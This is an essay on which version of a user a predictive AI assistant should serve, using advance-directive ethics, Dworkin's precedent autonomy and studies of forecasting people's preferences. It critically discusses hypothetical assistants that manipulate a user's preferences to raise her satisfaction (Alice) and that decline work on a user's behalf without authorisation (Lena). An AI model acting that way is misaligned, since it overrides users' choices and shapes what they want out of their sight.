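# Which version of the user should a predictive AI assistant serve?

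## What does it mean to serve one version of a user?

A predictive assistant is an AI system that forecasts what its user will want and can act on the forecast. An anticipatory action is one it takes based on a forecast, before the user asks. People change their minds, so a system that acts for someone over months or years has to work from a particular picture of that person: what they decided last year, what they want today, what they will probably want in the spring, or what they would want if they knew more. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since at least the 1980s over a similar problem involving patients who left instructions about their care and then lost the ability to decide for themselves.

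Companies already offer assistants of this kind. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes the company's "dots" as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The product page for a rival, Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, shows an assistant that has filled in a county health permit form for a café owner and waits for the owner's agreement before paying the $640 fee. It then asks the county for an inspection on November 6 or 7. The example shows no separate approval for this request. The owner's approval of the permit may have covered the inspection date too, but the assistant still relied on a guess about which dates would suit.

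### Alice and Lena

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of users whose preferences change. One of its examples has higher stakes than an inspection date. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her live more healthily. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food.

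Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than steadily encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her eating fast food, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who gave the original instruction might be horrified. Carroll and colleagues ask whether we should still call such an assistant aligned, which is hard to answer without first saying which Alice it was supposed to serve.

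Lena's case is also invented, and in hers nothing has gone wrong yet. She has not thought of leaving her job, but her assistant, which reads her messages and calendar, forecasts an 80% chance that she will want to leave by spring. If she does, she would have to abandon any long project or stay on to finish it. The assistant could start declining long projects for her now.

Suppose the 80% forecast is accurate. Then out of every five people with a forecast like Lena's, four will want to leave by spring, and one will still be happily employed but will have missed some good projects. The harm to that one person is obvious. The refusals are also a problem for the other four, though less obviously, because at the time they too want to stay, or at least have no wish to leave, and even a perfect forecast wouldn't change that.

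Alice has told her assistant two things that conflict, and Lena has told hers nothing. These two cases cover most of the ways in which "do what the user wants" fails to tell an assistant what to do.

### Four versions of one person

Here, "self" means the user as they are at some time or under some condition. The term doesn't imply that the user is several people.

| Version of the user | Alice | Lena |
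|---|---|---|
| Earlier self: the user as they were when they decided | Told the assistant to refuse unhealthy food | Took the job and agreed to its projects |
| Present self: the user as they are now | Wants fast food | Has no wish to leave |
| Predicted self: the user as they are forecast to become | May regret the meal, or may stop caring about her diet | Probably wants to leave by spring |
| Idealised self: the user as they would be if fully informed and reflective | Perhaps eats well and allows exceptions | Depends on facts about the job that she has not looked into |

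Which self counts as the present one changes over time. When Alice gave her instruction, she was the present self, and the woman ordering fast food was a future self she foresaw and wanted to guard against. Both cases therefore involve a forecast, but Alice made hers about herself and attached an instruction to it, while in Lena's case a machine made the forecast and nobody has given an instruction.

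Lena's assistant can find out whether it was right about her predicted self by waiting until spring, but it can never observe what her idealised self would choose, because a fully informed Lena will never exist. An assistant that claims to serve the idealised self therefore has to rely on someone's theory about what good reflection would lead to.

The predicted self poses a different problem, because the assistant can help create it. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, point out that preferences can change, and that behaviour shapes preferences as well as following from them. They use the word "intercept" for when a system anticipates a person's initiative and acts first. Suppose Lena's assistant turns down long projects all winter. By March she has had a run of short, forgettable tasks, her colleagues have stopped offering her anything better, and she wants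 to leave. The assistant's log will record the forecast as a success, though the assistant may have caused the change it predicted. Preference influence is a change in what the user wants that the assistant's own conduct causes.

### Preference, forecast, interest, authorisation

Most bad arguments for acting early slide from one of these four things to another, usually without anyone noticing.

A preference is a fact about the user, such as Alice wanting fast food this evening. A forecast of a preference is a belief the assistant holds about the user, with a probability attached. It can be well or badly founded, and the user may be unaware of it. If the assistant has evidence that Lena will want to leave, it is a mistake for it to conclude "Lena wants to leave, with 80% confidence", because the probability that she currently wants to leave may be close to zero.

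An interest is a stake a person has in how something turns out, whether or not they are thinking about it. Alice's health matters to how her life goes even when she would rather not hear about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* separates well-being interests, which concern how well the person fares, from autonomy interests, which concern whether others heed the person's choices. If the assistant refuses to order the food, it probably serves Alice's well-being but goes against her autonomy interest in what she has chosen tonight, though it also honours a choice she made earlier. So saying that refusal is "in her interest" does not settle the matter unless we specify which interest we mean, and whether we mean her earlier choice or tonight's.

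An authorisation is permission the user has given. Alice authorised her assistant to refuse her, but Lena has authorised nothing about long projects, even if she would very likely approve. The Hartford Institute for Geriatric Nursing's *Healthcare Decision Making* allows capable patients to delegate their decisions to someone they trust, but states that delegation "must be explicitly confirmed, not inferred". A daughter who has guessed her father's wishes correctly for years still has no authority to decide for him until he gives it to her.

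Acting without being asked is still sometimes fine. People save seats for friends and draft letters for their bosses on a guess, and nobody minds, because the friend can sit elsewhere and the boss can throw the letter away. Declining a project is different because it speaks for Lena to other people, who will act on it.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as one that acts on the user's behalf in line with the user's expectations, which means choosing actions that won't surprise the user. An assistant should ask permission before trying a new way of doing things. Lena's assistant clearly fails this standard, because she would be astonished to learn why the projects had dried up. Alice's case is harder to judge. A refusal ought not to surprise her, since she asked for it, but she has just told the assistant to stop.

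### How medicine decides for people who cannot

Doctors and judges have had to choose between versions of a person for decades, often with a life at stake, and their vocabulary for it is more exact than any in the literature on assistants. They start from the principle that a physician must ultimately defer to a patient who is able to make the decision.

That ability is decision-making capacity. Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity for a given decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate the decision by any means. Someone who can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances, such as one in simple language, counts as able to understand. Hawkins and Charland (2008), in *Decision-Making Capacity*, note that many Western jurisdictions presume that adults have the capacity to make their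 own medical decisions. Philosophers and clinicians often divide capacity slightly differently from the statute, into understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice, and some also require that the person have values on which to base a decision.

A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision, not in general. A woman with early dementia may be unable to weigh two courses of chemotherapy but still able to choose her lunch or say who should look after her money. A foolish or inconsistent choice does not show that someone lacks capacity. Alice, with the menu open, has capacity by any of these tests, because she understands what fast food does to her, can weigh it, and has made clear what she wants.

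When a patient does lack capacity, a surrogate decides, often a relative. The patient may have prepared for this with an advance directive, an instruction made while competent about how others are to treat them afterwards. Some directives only name the surrogate. Others, which people often call living wills, give substance: do not prolong my life if I enter a persistent vegetative state, say, or keep treating me whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the orthodox order in which a surrogate should proceed:

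1. If there is a substantive advance directive, follow it.
2. If there is none, use substituted judgment: reconstruct, from the patient's past decisions and values, what they would have decided in these circumstances if they were able.
3. If that is impossible, because the patient never had capacity or left too little evidence, use the best interests standard and decide by what is good for them.

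The reason for the ranking is respect for autonomy. The argument is that if other people should put a competent patient's decision above their own view of her good, they should still do so after she can no longer decide, by following the decision she made or would have made. They turn to her good only when they cannot work out what that decision is. English law gives her good a larger role. Cardiff University's *mental capacity* guidance describes the 2005 Act as a framework for deciding in people's best interests, and the Act covers property and money as well as health.

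The best interests standard can be more personal than it sounds. Surrogates have mostly used it when they knew little about the patient, so they relied on what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain. But much of what is good for someone is getting what they care about, so a careful best interests decision for a person with a rich inner life can closely resemble substituted judgment. An assistant with a new user also has little more than generic defaults to go on, but it can ask the user what they want.

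The orthodox order was developed around patients who had lost consciousness, and a patient in a persistent vegetative state cannot have acquired new interests that clash with the old instruction. Patients with dementia can acquire such interests. The standard example is a woman who prizes her intellect and writes that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of her earlier decision, and others have attacked his argument on several grounds. The woman's case has the same structure as Alice's, but the stakes are higher. It is the main reason to borrow from medicine, because the people arguing about it had to explain why an old decision should or should not bind, and their reasons can be tested one at a time on a user with an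 assistant.

### The user can answer back

The medical analogy is limited because most users of an assistant are competent. In medicine, a directive takes effect once the patient can no longer decide, and until then she can change her mind. An assistant that followed the medical rules literally would defer to what Alice says now and never use the orthodox order. Any argument for giving her old instruction weight against her present request must therefore rest on something other than incapacity.

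Lena fits the scheme even less well. Substituted judgment means deciding as a person would if she were able to, and Lena is able to decide for herself. A surrogate for someone under anaesthetic might reasonably wonder what the patient will say on waking, but the orthodox order has no separate step for what a patient will come to want. The directive and the reconstruction are both based on the person as she was when competent, and the best-interests standard is based on what is good for her. The orthodox rules therefore offer the least guidance on the predicted self, which is the whole appeal of a predictive assistant.

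Asking the user is often the right solution, and one that a surrogate for an unconscious patient doesn't have. But Gabriel and colleagues observe that users cannot foresee everything an assistant might do for them when they first use it, and that many accept default terms without reading them, so blanket permission at sign-up means little. Repeated requests for permission, on the other hand, wear people out. The same person may also want incompatible things from an assistant. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of an AI agent for planning future medical care, one participant said that priorities change with age and family stage, but still preferred fixed legal documents to an agent that keeps learning. Some participants wanted the agent to defend their stated wishes against objecting relatives, though with a human signing off.

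The question itself may affect Lena. If she had not thought of leaving her job, it would be strange to hear "There is an 80% chance you will want to leave by spring; shall I start turning down long projects?" The experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) suggest that an AI's prediction can change how people reason about their own future actions, tying what they expect to do to what the system predicts. Some participants gave the AI this authority with no information about whether it could predict anything, and similar effects appeared with a virtual agent, a language-model assistant and the bare label "AI". The experiments leave open how people respond to a system that has visibly been right about them before, which is the position a user will be in after living with an assistant for a year. The assistant could ask Lena about long projects without mentioning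 the number. That would disturb her less, but she would be deciding without knowing the prediction that prompted the question.

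## How well can anyone forecast what a person will want?

The 80% in Lena's case is invented. Whether an assistant could produce a real number like it depends on what it has to estimate. Reporting a preference she already has is easiest. If Lena has told her assistant that she hates meetings before ten, it only has to look that up. Predicting her answer to a new question is harder. She would have a view on a six-month project in another city, but nobody has asked her. Forecasting that she will want to leave by spring is harder still, because she has no such wish today to check the forecast against.

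### Relatives guessing for patients

Medicine has the longest record of measuring such forecasts, because substituted judgment requires relatives to predict a patient's choice. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In each study, researchers described an illness to the patient, asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked the surrogate to predict the answers. One question was whether the patient would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped while they were in a coma after a major stroke, breathing by machine. Surrogates were right in 68% of 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

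The finding about discussion is surprising, and some studies contradict it. A table in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes two small ones. In one, with 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. Overall, surrogate agreement in the table ranges from 33% to 100% with a median of 71%, so 68% seems about right as an average.

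People tend to overestimate how well they know their partner's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners had said. More than 80% felt they knew those wishes rather well or very well, but the share who answered exactly right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Confidence was somewhat informative, since people who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well scored about half a point higher, out of three, than people who said they knew little. But 42% of those who felt well informed were wrong about how much their partner cared about choosing where to die.

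All of these percentages need to be compared with a baseline, and the forecasters often look worse when they are. The couples' best result, 81%, was in predicting whether the partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought recovery unlikely. But 94.6% of respondents said they would refuse, so a stranger who gave that answer every time would have beaten the spouses. The spouses could also answer "no idea", which lowered their score, but even without those answers they were right only about 91% of the time.

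*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* includes an even starker case. In one scenario, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates predicted the choice with 96% accuracy. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting that every patient would want it would have been 97.5% accurate. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

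Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond chance. Here 97.5% of patients said yes, and so did 97.5% of surrogates, so they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time even if the researchers had paired them at random. Kappa is the actual agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest that difference could be. In this case it is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In another of the study's scenarios, kappa was slightly below zero, although surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time.

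### Predicting from strangers' answers

If most people want the same thing, a predictor may not need to consult relatives. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a very crude rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuses it otherwise. The rule took no account of who the patient was, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, against 78.4% for surrogates on the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios that could be compared were easier.

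Machine learning has improved on this only modestly. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information of the kind found in health records, and a third used more detailed information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6%. In the couples study, which drew on the same Swiss survey, 63.3% of respondents wanted resuscitation. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best model was perhaps seven percentage points more accurate than simply predicting that everyone would want resuscitation.

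Such a model will also learn people's mistakes along with their preferences. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2024) found that older Swiss adults who overestimated the chances of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model that predicts their answers correctly would be accurate about the present self but quite possibly wrong about the idealised self, who knows the survival rates.

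According to Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no clinic had adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since researchers first proposed one. They blame the design of the models, which offer a few general preferences and do not account for the setting, the time available or the people involved. A separate dispute is whether following even a good prediction would respect the patient's autonomy.

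### Simulating a named individual

Language models can take in far more about a person than a demographic profile. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes.

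The 2024 version of this study became known for a figure of 85%, which is easy to misread as 85% of answers right. It is a ratio: the simulations' accuracy divided by how often people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and has these results:

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
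| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview plus the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using an open model trained on other participants' answers to the target questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details were barely better than knowing nothing about the person, and the interview added another nine points. That is a real gain, but the ratio makes it look better than it is, since giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same ratio. Some of the gain came from simply looking up answers, the easiest task, because the interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, they gave the model something to infer from. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably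 has no supervisor at work.

The participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. The extra information didn't help here. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own repeat choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. This is the more worrying result for a predictive assistant, because it mostly has to predict people's choices rather than their survey answers.

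Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got even weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins", language models supplied with one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and ran 19 new studies on the twins and the humans they imitated. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a particular job. The researchers scored each answer by how close it was to the human's, so a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 on a seven-point scale gets 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic information, 0.734 for a model given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

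So twins built from 500 answers about a person did almost no better than a short demographic description, at least on this measure. They were better at ranking people, with answers that correlated with the humans' at about 0.20, against 0.145 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins answer 3 and 5, the order is right but both answers are wrong. A company could use a ranking like that to decide which users to ask about their jobs, but Lena's assistant couldn't use it to learn what Lena wants.

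Park and colleagues may have found so much more benefit from personal data because they used different models and scoring, but the questions probably matter too. Predicting survey attitudes from an interview and other survey answers is easier than predicting reactions to a new experiment. Newer models alone didn't close the gap in Peng and colleagues' tests, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

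The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's, tended towards what is socially desirable, and showed perfect knowledge on factual questions where their humans did not. Such a simulation seems well informed and reasonable because the model failed to reproduce the person's ignorance and quirks. It could easily be mistaken for the person's idealised self, but that failure is not evidence of what the person would choose after learning the facts.

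Forecasts may be least accurate for unusual people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, asked six language models to fill in two American surveys as people with given demographic profiles. They then measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. Under the main settings, all six models covered the real respondents less well than a simple program that picked each answer independently, using only the overall human percentages. The models had only demographic profiles to work from, so an assistant with years of someone's messages should do better. But the study shows that a model can give plausible answers to individual questions and still miss the combinations of views that real people hold.

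### Preferences that do not exist yet

The surrogate studies share a weakness that matters for Lena. Researchers count a surrogate as correct when the surrogate's answer matches what a competent person said they would want in a coma. The person's statement is itself a forecast, and nobody can ask the comatose patient whether it was correct. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use hypothetical scenarios because they have no way to find out what incapacitated patients want at the time.

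Waiting for patients to recover doesn't fully solve the problem. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to build a personalised predictor from language models. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they point out that a recovered patient may not say what they would have said before falling ill, because the illness may have changed what they value. They propose comparing predictions with what people say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering it. They accept that this would still leave some uncertainty.

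*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable over time and across changes in health, while about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. As a rough illustration, suppose a surrogate has a 68% chance of being right about a patient's yes-or-no choice today, and 30% of patients later reverse that choice, whether or not the surrogate was right. The surrogate will match the later choice if they were right and the patient didn't change (0.68 × 0.70), or if they were wrong and the patient did (0.32 × 0.30), which comes to about 57%. Real changes won't be spread so evenly, but errors about present preferences and later changes in those preferences compound.

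People are poor at affective forecasting, or predicting their own feelings, so asking them about their futures helps less than one might hope. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main finding, the impact bias, which is that people overestimate how long achievements will make them happy and setbacks will make them miserable. One cause is focalism, or concentrating on the event and forgetting the rest of life. Another is immune neglect, or failing to foresee how well one will cope. A third is projection bias, the assumption that one's current state will last, which leads people to underestimate how much they will change.

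Suppose Lena's assistant asks how she would feel if her team moved to another office. She says she would hate it and would quit. Because of focalism, she may be thinking about the commute and not about her colleagues or her salary. Because of immune neglect, she may overlook that she might be used to it by the second month. The assistant has reported her present preference correctly, but her prediction of how she would feel could still be wrong. The assistant could instead look at what other people did after similar moves. That avoids relying on Lena's imagination, but it treats her as a typical case, which is already a source of error in the simulations.

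The evidence for forecasting a preference like Lena's wish to leave is therefore thin. Shalowitz et al., Peng et al. and Park et al. all compared predictions with answers people could already give. None recorded a forecast about a named person, waited months for a new preference to form, and then checked the forecast. Park et al. retested people after only two weeks, so their 72.8% is not an estimate of how often an assistant would correctly predict what someone will want months later.

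### What would make an 80% forecast trustworthy?

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. One forecast can't establish this. If an assistant gives an 80% chance that Lena will leave her job and she stays, it may still be calibrated, and if she leaves, a careless assistant that gave the same forecast would look just as good. Even over 100 such forecasts, a perfectly calibrated assistant would usually be right between 72 and 88 times. One person makes only a few decisions as large as leaving a job, so the evidence that an assistant is calibrated on them has to come from other people.

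Calibration alone isn't enough either. Imagine 100 users who are happy in their jobs, ten of whom will want to leave within the year. Assistant A gives each user a 10% chance of wanting to leave. Assistant B gives 20 users a 40% chance each, and eight of them do want to leave. It gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance each, and two of them want to leave.

Both assistants are perfectly calibrated. If each must make a yes-or-no prediction, both will predict "stays" for everybody, because nobody's probability of changing is above 50%, and both will be right 90% of the time. But all their correct predictions will be about people who needed no forecast, and both will be wrong about all ten people who change, the ones an assistant that looks ahead is supposed to help. Assistant B's probabilities are still useful in a way its accuracy score doesn't measure, because if it asked its 20 higher-risk users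 how work was going, it would reach eight of those ten.

The Brier score does distinguish the two assistants. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability that a person will change and the outcome, which is 1 if they changed and 0 if they didn't, so lower is better. Assistant A scores 0.090 and Assistant B 0.0675. A company that advertises its assistant's accuracy should at least also publish a score like this and the result for people whose preferences changed, because an assistant that assumes nobody ever changes can look excellent on accuracy alone.

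### Forecasts that alter the result

Some systems let people talk to a predicted version of themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 192 people aged 18 to 28, each facing a real decision, such as whether to go to graduate school or start work. A control group used guided imagination, while the others talked to avatars of themselves 30 years older. Each avatar combined an aged photograph, a clone of the participant's voice, and a language model's story of the life that followed a particular choice.

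People who met only one future self shifted towards the option that self had taken. Those who met a future self for each option moved in both directions. For another group, the system generated a third option from the person's goals and values and added an avatar for it, and more people adopted a new alternative than in the control group. That could help someone who hadn't thought of the alternative. But the avatars changed people's choices even though nobody will know for 30 years whether any avatar described the future correctly. The researchers call the avatars simulations and warn against treating them as prophecies.

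This makes forecasts hard to test once an assistant has shared them or acted on them. Turning down Lena's long projects could make the forecast come true, but acting early can also make a sound forecast look wrong. Suppose the assistant predicts that she will want to leave and moves her late calls to the morning, and in spring she is content. The log shows a failed forecast, although she might well have wanted to leave if the assistant had done nothing. In both cases, nobody can observe what she would have wanted without the assistant's intervention.

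A company could run a cleaner test by recording forecasts for many consenting users and choosing half of them at random. For that half, the assistant would neither reveal the forecast nor act on it until the date had passed. Those users' answers would show how good the forecasts were, and comparing them with the other half's would show how much the assistant's conduct had changed what people wanted. The final question would need to be placed among several others to avoid prompting the answer. A drawback is that some users in the randomly chosen half would go through the winter without help they would have welcomed.

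## Why might an earlier decision keep its authority?

Alice told her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food, and later told it to forget that. Her first instruction can still count only if some decisions keep their authority after the person's wishes change. Ronald Dworkin thought that some do. He defended a right he called precedent autonomy, which is a person's right to have others follow the decisions they made while competent, after they have lost capacity, even if they now want something else. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defended this right for people with dementia. His 1993 book *Life's Dominion* repeats the paper's central claim almost word for word, as a passage quoted by Newton (1999), in *Precedent Autonomy*, shows.

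Dworkin assumes throughout that someone with severe dementia is still the person who made the decision, and he admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if that were false. Nobody doubts that Alice is still the person who made her earlier decision.

### Why let people choose badly?

Dworkin starts by asking why other people should mostly have to let competent adults smoke, make poor investments and refuse blood transfusions that would save their lives.

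One popular answer, which Dworkin calls the evidentiary view, is that each person generally knows their own interests better than anyone else does. Experience shows that we are usually wrong when we feel sure a friend is making a mistake, so in the long run people fare better if nobody can overrule them.

He rejects the evidentiary view because we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them. Many smokers would prefer not to smoke and agree with their doctors that it is bad for them, but they smoke anyway. A patient may refuse treatment she knows she needs because someone else would otherwise go without. A defender of the view could reply that a blanket rule against interfering works best overall, even if it gets a few cases wrong. But it would be easy to add an exception for people who admit they are harming themselves, and hardly anyone wants one.

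Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view, which values autonomy because it makes each person responsible for shaping their life around their own convictions and character. Autonomy, he writes, "allows us to lead our own lives rather than being led along them". He doesn't assume people are consistent, and mentions people who are fanatical about their health but still smoke. On his view, the right to autonomy protects the capacity to direct one's life, even in people who use it badly or hardly at all.

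Suppose a woman of 60 writes that doctors should not prolong her life if she develops severe dementia. On the evidentiary view, her directive carries little weight, because she has never been in those circumstances and her desires will almost certainly have changed by the time she is. Research on affective forecasting weakens the directive further, since people tend to underestimate how well they will cope. Her wishes once she has severe dementia are also poor evidence of her interests, so her doctors would have to work out for themselves what is good for her.

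On the integrity view, she has made the kind of decision that autonomy protects, because she has decided what sort of life she wants to have led. She may not need to know how dementia feels to decide that, although it depends on her reasons. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was relying on a forecast that could be wrong. But if she would find such an ending degrading however pleasant it felt, being happy with dementia would not prove her wrong.

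In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin applies the argument to a hard case, which Carter retells in *Advance Directives* (2022). A medical student, Andrew Firlik, met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He concludes that respecting her autonomy means letting her die. He also argues that this would be better for Margo, given her critical interests, or what she judged to make her life as a whole good, but he intends the argument from autonomy not to depend on this claim.

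Dworkin argues that Margo's present contentment can't cancel the directive because she has lost the capacity that autonomy protects. He means a general ability to see particular decisions as part of a whole life, whereas the legal test of capacity concerns one decision at a time. People with mild dementia still have this general ability if their choices are reasonably stable and fit the life they led before. People whose demands systematically contradict one another have lost it. So has a patient who has lucid spells but wants something quite different in each, because directing a life requires aims that last from one spell to the next.

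### The Witness who begs for blood

Dworkin uses several versions of one case to test whether autonomy protects only what a person decides now. A Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions, formally instructs doctors in writing not to give him one, even if he asks for it. Later he needs blood to survive, and he begs for it.

If the patient is competent when he begs for blood, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him. There are two possible explanations for this. Perhaps past decisions matter only as evidence of what someone wants now, and the plea is better evidence. In that case, precedent autonomy is an illusion. Or perhaps the plea is a new decision by someone still in charge of his own life, who can therefore cancel his earlier one.

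To separate these explanations, Dworkin supposes that the accident that made the transfusion necessary also left the Witness deranged. He still begs for blood, but everyone is confident that he will recover his senses and be appalled to have received it. The transfusion doesn't violate his autonomy if only present wishes matter, but it does if only a competent decision can cancel an earlier competent one. Dworkin thinks it does, and Carter, who rejects most of Dworkin's argument, agrees that the doctors should refuse.

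Perhaps, though, we want to refuse the Witness's plea only because we can foresee his horror when he recovers. To test this, Dworkin changes the case again. The Witness is now competent and begs for blood because he finds that he wants to live, but everyone is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would still give him the blood.

| The Witness when he begs | What he is expected to think later | What Dworkin would do |
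|---|---|---|
| Competent | Dworkin leaves this open | Give the blood |
| Deranged | Appalled once he recovers | Withhold the blood |
| Competent | Appalled tomorrow | Give the blood |

The last two patients are both expected to regret the transfusion, but Dworkin treats them differently, so expected regret can't be his reason for withholding the blood. He thinks the expected regret matters only because it confirms that the deranged Witness had not changed his mind before he lost his senses.

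The table leaves out patients like Margo, who have lost their capacity and will never recover to regret anything. Dworkin extends his verdict to them because they too lack the capacity to cancel their earlier decisions. He calls the consequences austere. If a man with severe dementia pleads for the life-prolonging care he once refused, his right to autonomy requires doctors to deny it. Dworkin accepts that we may be unable to deny him care, or may have other good reasons to treat him, but says that treating him would violate his autonomy.

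### When an earlier decision does not bind

An earlier decision keeps its authority only if the person did not change their mind while still in charge of their life. The change counts even if it was unwise or not thought through. In a note, Dworkin assumes that giving in to great temptation against one's settled convictions can be an exercise of autonomy. He warns against confusing people who can live by their convictions but don't with people who have lost that capacity. In his example, a Jehovah's Witness tells doctors to refuse him a blood transfusion even if he later pleads for one. Dworkin thinks the doctors should honour the plea if the Witness is still competent when he makes it. Self-binding directives, which instruct other people to overrule one's later requests, would therefore need a stronger defence than precedent autonomy provides.

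Dworkin is less careful about how to tell that someone has lost the capacity. He suggests that choices "radically discontinuous" with a person's previous values may be a sign of it. Such choices can't be enough evidence on their own, because Dworkin still respects the competent Witness's plea, which goes against the faith he has lived by. If they were enough, every religious convert would look incompetent. An assistant that has learned a user's habits could easily make this mistake by treating an uncharacteristic request as a sign that something is wrong with the user.

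The right also requires an actual past decision, made with the present circumstances in mind. Dworkin describes a family who persuaded a judge to end a patient's treatment by arguing that he had been a vital man who loved physical activity and so would not want to live without it. They may well have been right, but the patient had not made that decision himself. The point of autonomy is to let people build their own lives, and Dworkin doesn't think it entitles others to build the life they think best fits someone's character. Most people with dementia never made such a decision, so precedent autonomy has no bearing on their care.

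For Dworkin, a guess about what a patient would have chosen is useful only as evidence of what is good for them. This conflicts with the orthodox view, which ranks substituted judgment above best interests out of respect for autonomy. If he is right, even a computer that predicted perfectly what patients would have chosen would only supply better evidence about their interests.

### Can a wish that has gone still count?

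Vogelstein argues in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the strongest of the desires they now hold competently. His example is Jane, who has severe dementia and lives happily in a nursing home. She catches a bacterial infection that antibiotics would easily cure. Years ago she signed a directive refusing all life-saving treatment if she were ever in this condition, because she did not want people to remember her as someone who "withered away". She no longer has that aversion, or any concept of the dignity she was defending.

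Jane has no competent desire for or against the antibiotics. Vogelstein concludes that neither choice would respect or violate her autonomy, so the staff should do what is best for her well-being, which is to treat her. This avoids some awkward claims that other arguments for treating Jane rely on, such as that she has become a different person, or that doctors may override an autonomous choice for the patient's own good. It also leaves most directives in force, because patients who are unconscious or delirious usually still have the desires behind their instructions, even if they can't express them.

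John K. Davis, a defender of precedent autonomy whom Vogelstein discusses, thinks our intuitions about lost desires are misleading. People who lose a desire have usually acquired a competing one. For example, a baseball fan who no longer wants to attend every Red Sox game would now rather spend some evenings with his family. Because we so often see former desires give way to current ones, we may wrongly conclude that former desires never count, even when nothing has replaced them.

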